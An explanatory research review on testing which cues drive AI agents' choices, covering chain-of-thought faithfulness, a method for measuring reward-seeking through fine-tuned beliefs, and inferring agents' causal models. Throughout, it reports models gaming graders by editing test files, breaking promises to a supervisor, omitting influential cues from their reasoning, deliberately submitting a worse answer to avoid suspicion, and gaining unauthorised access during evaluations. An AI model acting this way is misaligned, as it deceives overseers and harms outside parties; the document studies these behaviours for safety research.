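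In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site. The model, Gemma 3 27B, looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The channel belongs to a famous streamer, but its name was also in the prompt as the default value for a different tool. When the system changed that default to a made-up name, the behaviour disappeared, so the model had been copying the name from the prompt.

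### Whether the agent's own account can replace the experiment

Although it would be much easier to ask the agent why it acted, or to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, these explanations can omit a cue that affected the choice. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

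Matton and colleagues score how faithfully a model's explanations reflect what influenced its answers. They list the concepts in a question and use another language model to change or remove them one at a time. They measure how far each edit shifts the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. On questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, and the margins of error are wide. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited the vital signs, which had much less effect.

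Newer studies mostly use a simpler test. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%. A model that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

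Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and found that they mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. The low figures therefore don't hold for every model, but even the best one omitted about a tenth of these hints. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the measured mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the software inferred the stated decision from the last matching phrase or read it from an explicit tag.

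*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair point about what "faithful" means, but it matters less to someone looking for shortcuts, because reading the reasoning won't reveal a cue it omits, whatever the cause of the omission.

The same thing happens with cues that nobody planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose concepts that might affect hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and tested each on hundreds or thousands of paired applications. The test counts only pairs in which the decision flips, which should happen about equally often in both directions if a concept has no systematic effect. The paper reports a concept if the flips clearly go more often in one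 direction and the model's reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of them. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

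Agents get much of their input from tools, which can make it harder to tell from their reasoning which cues they act on. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models text that revealed a user's leanings, such as their politics, before a question on which opinions differ. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted only questions on which the model stayed neutral without the text. All 15 models were more likely to follow the user's leaning without stating a decision to do so in their reasoning when the text came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that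 the models became less open about text in the user's message.

Asking a model whether a cue mattered doesn't work well either. Karvonen and colleagues collected cases in which a model's answer agreed with a hint, then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not this was true. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. It answered yes in none of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its moral judgement, and in 19% of those in which a hint had changed its answer to an exam question. Training on the results of prompt edits made both models' answers more accurate. But in a related test, a model trained on another model's results predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The training therefore seems to teach a model facts about how it tends to behave rather than give it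 access to its reasons.

However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best models it corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In some tasks, the written reasoning also plainly drives the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that move log files, some of which are locked, using pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. When the reasoning was kept fixed and the history changed, the action changed in at most two pairs.

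An agent's reasoning is worth reading for hypotheses, and the analyst should test any odd cue that appears in it. A cue may still have affected the agent's actions even if it doesn't appear there.

### What makes a text edit a fair intervention

An edit to a prompt intervenes on a single variable only if it changes nothing else that matters. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' work, separates the difference between two versions of a text into four parts: the change the experimenter wanted, accidental changes to what should affect the grade, other side effects of the rewriting, and noise, which is the only part that more runs reduce.

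The edit must not change the task. If adding a cue also makes a question clearer or gives the agent new information, a different action may be the right response. This may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate bomb-making instructions after Ward and colleagues added a sentence about what the user already knew.

Tone is harder to control, because experimenters often have a language model write the edits. Suppose an analyst tests whether politeness affects an agent by having a model rewrite a rude, badly spelled request as a polite one. The rewriting model will probably correct the spelling too. In *RATE* (2024), the analyst therefore has the model turn the polite version back into a rude one and compares those two versions, which both have good spelling. The side effects cancel as long as the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions.

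The apparent source of the text also has to stay the same, because Gema and colleagues found that a source can matter even when the words don't change. An analyst who deletes a sentence from the user's message and puts a different one in a search result has changed both the wording and the source. Gema and colleagues also left out responses in which a model remarked that it might be in a test, since an artificial-looking edit can itself become a cue.

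Many edits fail such requirements. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether each pair of edits changed anything besides the intended concept, which removed 42% of their candidate concepts. Some odd combinations still got through, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. To test the whole procedure, they secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants without revealing this in its reasoning. The procedure caught 34 of the 40 planted biases and missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an open mention of the bias.

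Some cues are difficult to remove with a single edit. Matton and colleagues note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a CV reveals an applicant's gender through both a first name and a women's sports team, deleting only one may not change the decision, because the other remains. An analyst who doesn't also test deleting both could wrongly conclude that gender has no effect.

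## How can an agent's beliefs about what earns reward be tested?

A language-model agent can act on something that is not in its prompt, such as what it learned in training about earning a high score. In much of that training, an automated process called a *grader* scores each output, for instance by running tests on the model's code. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to get a high score behave alike. Their behaviour may differ when the grader scores an output wrongly, or when the models think their output won't be graded.

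*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker picks its actions for their effect on the score. A model can earn a high reward without being a reward-seeker. For example, it may fix bugs simply because training reinforced bug-fixing, without representing a grader at all.

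More varied training may not remove this tendency. Moving the coin in a few levels of CoinRun created episodes in which running to the end no longer earned the reward. But when the reward is the grader's approval, no training episode can separate the two, and a model that always correctly predicts the grader's judgment will score well in any environment.

The analyst has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Secretly changing the grader itself after training wouldn't reveal much, because the model couldn't detect the change.

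### Why a sentence in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to change an agent's belief about what earns reward is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The later version answered with an even number. Across these tests, the two versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs, but reasoned about the grader in writing in only 30% to 32%. So in at least 7% of runs, they took such actions without written reasoning about the grader.

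However, a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one published example and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. In another, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that. A model like this is reward-seeking, but the test would score it as loyal to users. A model may also not believe the prompt, especially if the stated preference is odd, such as OpenAI's leadership insisting on a particular kind of loop.

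The researchers therefore train the belief into the model with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which some claim is true. They then train the model to predict this text, much as it first learned from ordinary text. The goal is for the model to act on the claim as well as repeat it when asked.

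### Setting the grader against another party

Suppose an analyst trains a model to believe that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But graders usually reward what users like, so the model may have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please the users instead.

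A model that learns what one party prefers may infer that another party prefers the same thing. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, and it ruined their early experiments. They had trained models to please one known party, but the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party's preference the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

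Their solution is to give the grader and another party opposite preferences:

1. Choose two ways of doing the same thing, such as comprehensions and for-loops, so that using one means not using the other.
2. Generate documents about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another party, such as users, prefers for-loops. Each party gets about 4,600 documents.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
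4. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of valid answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. If the documents merely make comprehensions more salient, both copies will use more of them and the effect will largely cancel. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may ignore both parties, give them equal weight, or have never learned what the documents say.

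The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because the model being tested might copy the behaviour. The researchers also used two style choices with no right answer: single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops when something goes wrong. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, the requirements of a fictional EU law on code clarity.

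The paper mostly reports the gap in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

### Models trained to please a known party

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they first instructed the model to act for that party in a workspace where the parties' preferences conflicted, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained the copy on the result.

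On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in all three.

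Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the user-pleasing model rather than to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Its gaps had also moved towards users compared with the original's. This explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap doesn't reliably show whom a model was trained to please. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence. They also concede that their brief training probably instilled surface patterns, so the check provides weaker evidence about deeply rooted reward-seeking.

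### Measuring o3 at different stages of training

The main experiment compares four *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The four parties form six pairs. Testing each pair on three style features in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

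Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or EU law. In pairings without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. These pairings serve as a control, because their gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents or more willing to obey anyone mentioned in them. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but small and uncertain on two of the other evaluations.

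The promise task also tested honesty. The agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these two priorities. The researchers ran each condition about 300 times and counted broken promises.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
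|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 for the late one. In one published run, the late checkpoint's reasoning first mentioned that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up. The checkpoint made the promise, then broke it by using the tool.

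Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time, so the belief that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour. Almost all of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoint may have assumed all along that the grader rewarded completion.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting value. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This effect can't by itself explain the difference between the two copies, since both were trained on such text, but it does mean that neither rate shows how the original checkpoint would behave. The gap was also small in the early checkpoint and much larger in the late one on a second task, in which an agent is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

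### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to *reward-hack*, meaning to get a high score without doing the task properly. Redwood had trained them on coding problems graded only by unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so these two models provide a more independent check than the ones the team trained itself.

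| Model | Average gap favouring the grader, original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for one style choice, between comprehensions and loops, on the short Python problems. On the other tasks, the reward-hacking models also generally favoured the grader more than the original models did, but the results for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task were too uncertain to be useful.

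If a model had learned only to tamper with test files, we wouldn't expect it to write loops differently. The larger gaps therefore suggest that the training taught something more general about satisfying graders. Before seeing this measurement, Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

### What could be wrong with the measurement

Fine-tuning produces a new model, so the results may not apply to the original model the analyst wants to understand. Højmark and colleagues assume that their documents change only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models before and after fine-tuning on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The documents about the grader may also be more convincing than those about its opponent, which would inflate the gap in every model. That difference can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, because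 all of them were fine-tuned on the same documents.

A result near zero is hard to trust. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, models that could state the implanted facts when asked didn't always recall them during a task, especially a complex one. A more capable model might also recognize the belief as implanted and hide its real preferences. The researchers searched their runs for signs that models doubted the implanted facts and found no clear cases.

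*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the first attempt to repeat the experiment on another model. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, and the o3 result may not be typical because it comes from only one training run. But the documents might also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs. Testing the method on a copy of Olmo trained to please its grader would help decide between these explanations, because a working method should detect the change.

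A positive gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model that wants approval for its own sake and a model that wants approval so that developers won't modify it would both follow the grader in these tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To predict what a model will do once graders lose their power over it, an analyst would need to know which motivation it has.

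### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training in varied environments, the usual remedy for shortcuts, may make reward-seeking more likely. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to push models towards tracking what the grader rewards, because this scores well in many environments.

Varying the training environments could strengthen this effect. If a training run has 10,000 episodes in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If the developers spread those episodes evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances, while a strategy that works in all of them still has 10,000.

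*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

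Arithmetic and trying to do what the user asked are also useful in many environments, so working across environments doesn't single out reward-seeking. The argument explains why training could favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. For training to favor it over a general habit of helping users, some environments must have graders that reward something users don't want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like this one.

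A model may also learn different motives for different settings. *RL creates split personas* argues, without new experiments, that a model trained with enough reinforcement learning adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. If so, a large gap on coding tasks would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in conversation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

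### When the agent recognises the test

Training a belief into the agent avoids putting a suspicious sentence in the prompt, but the task itself can still look like a test. If the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated, the results may not carry over to ordinary use. This problem affects every behavioural method, because an analyst can observe only what the agent does in the test.

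Comparing an agent's behavior on prompts with and without a cue can still understate the cue's effect if the agent suspects a test. Suppose the cue raises the rate of some action by 40 percentage points when the agent takes the situation to be real, and has no effect when it suspects a test. If the agent suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured effect will be 0.1 × 40, or 4 points. More runs would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 40.

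OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3. Gema and colleagues discarded runs in which the model remarked on the test, but this removes only the suspicions that the model writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of unwritten suspicions from the *system card* that Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

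Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. It also reports an intervention in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a run in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

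The o3 experiments also have this problem. In a published run where the late checkpoint chose single quotation marks, it speculated that the environment might be testing for consistent style. The high rate of broken promises may therefore show how the checkpoint behaves when it thinks a grader is scoring it, and it may behave differently when it thinks it is unobserved. An analyst could in principle study this with the same method, by training one copy to believe that someone checks a certain kind of task and another to believe that nobody does.

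An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that the model believed what it was told. If so, the attacks depended on the false causal assumption that nothing the agent did could affect anyone outside the test.

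Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that are weaker evidence of such a mistake, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. An agent might do either because it took the site for part of a test, or because it knew the site was real and put finishing the task first. The action alone doesn't show which. Running the agent again on two copies of the site, one with clear evidence that the site is real and one with clear evidence that it is a mock-up, would show whether the agent's belief about the site affects what it does.

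## Can an agent's causal model be worked out from its choices?

Højmark and colleagues trained new beliefs into a model and checked whether its behaviour changed. An analyst may instead want to measure a belief that an agent already has, such as the probability it assigns to one event causing another. Asking the agent is unreliable, and most policies can't answer questions. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a way to work out a causal model, including its probabilities, from how an agent's decisions change as the analyst alters the environment.

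### Measuring a belief by finding a switch point

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella before it can see the weather. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.6 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The analyst forces clouds to form with probability α and otherwise forces the day to stay dry. The agent knows α, but not which of the two the analyst has done.

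Let q be the probability that forced clouds bring rain. An agent without an umbrella gets wet only if the clouds form and then bring rain, which has probability αq. Leaving the umbrella at home is therefore worth 1 − αq on average. This is close to 1 when α is small, and it falls as α rises. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at α = 0.5, it acts as if the two options are equally good there:

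1 − 0.5q = 0.6, so q = 0.8.

The method works because the agent and the analyst both know α, so the analyst can use it to measure q. The agent doesn't have to state a probability, and the analyst doesn't have to see any rain. Richens and Everitt estimate the switch point by drawing the mixing probability at random many times and counting how often the agent makes each choice. If the agent is consistent, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch point is quicker, and ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth.

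The analyst also has to know what the outcomes are worth to the agent. If carrying the umbrella were worth 0.7 to this agent, the same switch at α = 0.5 would imply that q is 0.6.

An agent that puts q below 0.4 never switches, because leaving the umbrella at home is worth more than 0.6 even when clouds are certain. In that case, the analyst can mix forced clouds with forced rain instead of forced dry weather. If clouds form with probability α and rain falls otherwise, leaving the umbrella at home is worth α(1 − q). An agent that puts q at 0.2 will carry the umbrella until α reaches 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. In general, the analyst finds out what the agent does under the intervention of interest, then mixes that intervention with another under which a different action is clearly better.

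### Telling a cause from a sign

A barometer reads low before rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain. Taking an umbrella when the reading is low is sensible whether an agent treats the needle as a cause of rain or only as a sign of it, so watching the agent on ordinary days won't show which it assumes.

The analyst can instead tell the agent that, with probability α, someone has forced the needle low, and that the day will otherwise be dry. Suppose it rains one day in five. An agent that knows moving the needle doesn't affect the weather will never carry the umbrella, because leaving it at home is always worth at least 0.8. An agent that acts as if a forced low reading brings rain four times in five will switch at α = 0.5, as it did for clouds.

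If the agent never switches, the analyst learns only that the agent puts the chance of rain below 0.4. To measure it more finely, the analyst mixes in forced rain, once with the needle forced low and once with it forced high. If the agent switches at 0.75 both times, the implied chance of rain is 0.2 either way, so the agent treats the needle as having no effect. If it switches at 0.75 for a low needle and 0.67 for a high one, the implied chances are 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent acts as if lowering the needle doubles the chance of rain.

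The same comparison can separate direct causes from indirect ones. Richens and Everitt change the possible cause and hold fixed every other variable except the possible effect. For example, if a sea wind affects rain only by bringing clouds, changing the wind while holding the clouds fixed shouldn't change the implied chance of rain.

The analyst can then work backwards from the payoff. Suppose the agent acts as if clouds bring rain with probability 0.8 and clear skies never do. To estimate the wind's effect in the agent's model, the analyst forces a sea wind with probability α and a dry day otherwise. If the agent switches at α = 2/3, the implied chance of rain with a sea wind is 0.4 divided by 2/3, or 0.6. The implied chance that a sea wind brings clouds is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Any error in an early estimate, such as the 0.8, carries over into the later ones. The Alignment Forum post *summary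 of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same reasoning informally. To control the payoff despite disturbances, an agent has to take account of the payoff's causes, then of their causes, and so on.

### What Richens and Everitt proved

Their theorem makes five main assumptions:

- The analyst knows which variables make up the environment, including all common causes, and how the payoff depends on them and on the decision.
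- The agent knows which intervention is in force.
- The agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible, is at most δ under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it, shifting it or reversing it.
- The decision affects the payoff but not the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.
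- No single policy is best however the environment changes.

Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model includes the arrows and the probabilities, even for variables the agent can't observe, and it is exact if δ is zero. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find policies with low regret under these interventions.

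The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning exceptions require an exact coincidence in the numbers. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff varies without changing its average. The best decision would then stay the same, so no choice could reveal the variable's influence.

Assuming that the agent knows about the intervention makes its task easier, so the theorem covers more agents. Any agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. The assumption is still a practical obstacle for an analyst, because a network that receives only camera images has no input for α. The analyst could retrain the network in each altered environment, which the theorem permits because it doesn't specify where the policies come from. But as with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, retraining wouldn't show which causal assumptions the finished policy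 relies on. A language-model agent can read α in its prompt, but it may disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

The low-regret assumption matters most for finding shortcuts, because an agent that treats the barometer needle as a cause violates it. At α = 0.5, this agent carries the umbrella for a payoff of 0.6, when leaving it at home would give 0.9, so its regret is 0.3. Its switch point still shows the beliefs it acts as if it had, but the theorem no longer guarantees that those beliefs are close to the truth. If an analyst could establish that a policy has low regret under all these interventions, the policy couldn't depend much on any shortcut that those interventions would break. To establish this, the analyst would have to test the policy under all of them or have some other reason to trust it.

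### How regret blurs the model

The umbrella example also shows how regret limits the accuracy of the inferred probability. Suppose forced clouds bring rain with probability 0.8, so that the best agent switches at α = 0.5. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.02 has to switch between 0.475 and 0.525, because the wrong choice outside that range would give it a regret above 0.02. The implied probability of rain is then between 0.76 and 0.84. If regret can reach 0.04, the probability range roughly doubles, to between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small.

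This uncertainty can hide weak causes. If the possible range for a low needle reading overlaps the range for a high one, the procedure can't determine whether the needle matters, so it leaves out the arrow. With exact switch points, it never adds a false arrow. A missing arrow means the effect is absent or small relative to the agent's regret.

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes painkillers to patients with either of two diseases that can't be observed directly. An analyst could cure one disease throughout the population and watch how the doctor's prescriptions change. The analyst could then work out from these changes how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

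The agent in these tests was a program that calculated the best decision, not a trained network. It chose at random between the two decisions whenever the other one was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions before any intervention, the procedure still found the right graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow.

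These results may be too optimistic for real policies. Random mistakes on either side of the true switch point partly cancel out over many questions, but an agent that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes in a consistent direction. Asking it more questions would measure its mistaken assumption more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

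Unlike the umbrella carrier, most agents, such as robots and game-playing agents, act to change their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does. *Mediation* means that the agent's action affects its payoff through something in the environment.

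A workshop paper from May 2025, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, presents an algorithm called LearnCID. One of its examples is an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The agent observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The agent is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using the sprinkler.

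This agent's choices are harder to interpret than the umbrella carrier's. It might leave the sprinkler off because it expects rain, or because it acts as if the sprinkler doesn't work. LearnCID avoids this ambiguity by requiring the analyst to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, the analyst must know how likely the grass is to be wet, with and without rain, when the sprinkler is on and when it is off. The algorithm can then work out how the month affects the rain.

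In the paper's worked example, the agent's decision D affects B, and the analyst wants to know whether B affects A. The agent earns 1 if D equals A and 0 otherwise. The analyst forces B = 0 and mixes this with forcing A = 1. The agent switches between D = 1 and D = 0 when the share of B = 0 is 5/7. If p is the probability that A = 0 when B = 0, the two decisions are equally good at that point:

(5/7)p = (5/7)(1 − p) + 2/7, so p = 0.7.

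Repeating the procedure with B = 1 gives 0.1. Since B changes the probability of A, the graph needs an arrow from B to A.

LearnCID requires the agent to make the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions, while Richens and Everitt's theorem allows some regret. Ceriscioli and Mohan say in the workshop paper that they are working on an extension to imperfect agents. As before, the analyst must know all the variables and the payoff function.

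LearnCID takes the decision's direct effects as given, which limits its use for studying levers. For example, an analyst can't use it to find out whether the agent assumes that the sprinkler wets the grass.

An agent's choices can help reveal which delayed effects it assumes. For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan look at two consecutive steps and treat the earlier decision as another variable that the analyst can set. Suppose a farm's irrigation system moistens the soil by the following day. The analyst forces yesterday's irrigation on, then off, and checks whether the probability of moist soil implied by the agent's choices changes. If it does, the agent acts as if yesterday's irrigation affects the soil today. The analyst only needs to know in advance what a decision affects within the same step.

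The recovered graph can depend on the period studied. On two consecutive days in the rainy season, the soil is already wet and irrigation makes no difference, so the graph would have no arrow from irrigation to moisture. The arrow would appear in the dry season. Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest repeating the analysis for different periods, or adding time as a variable that the agent can respond to.

The number of questions LearnCID needs rises quickly with the number of variables. In the worst case, by their estimate, it has to find on the order of n² × 2ⁿ switch points for n variables with two values each. That is about 100,000 switch points for ten variables and 420 million for twenty, and each one takes many questions to find. The analyst can reduce the work by supplying known causes.

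Recordings could replace some of these questions, but they have to include interventions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) fits a causal model to recordings of several agents acting under *soft* interventions, which change how a variable behaves without necessarily fixing its value. In the paper, stronger interventions helped the model recover the causal mechanisms and predict more accurately in unfamiliar conditions.

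### Changing the goal instead of the environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goal while keeping its environment fixed. They consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment, receives a goal and chooses actions. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

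The analyst wants to know the probability p that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. For example, a robot might try to pick up a cup and succeed with probability p. The analyst gives the robot an either-or goal:

- **Option A:** First move left. Then try to pick up the cup n times, and succeed at most k times.
- **Option B:** First move right. Then try to pick up the cup n times, and succeed more than k times.

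The robot's first move shows which option it is pursuing. It can't make Option A easier by failing on purpose, because the goal specifies the action it must take on each attempt. It has to return to the starting state between attempts, so the proof assumes that every state is reachable.

Option B is more likely to succeed when k is small, and as the analyst raises k, the better choice changes to A around the middle of the range of likely results. Suppose p = 0.7 and n = 10. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the better choice switches at k = 7. The paper's estimate of p is (k − 0.5)/n at the switch, which gives 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch is at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

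The theorem allows for an imperfect agent. Its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate on every goal with up to N sub-goals, where δ is now a proportional shortfall. The number of sub-goals, called the *depth*, is 2n + 1 for a goal with n attempts. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5, this formula gives the following limits:

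| Attempts | Depth | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
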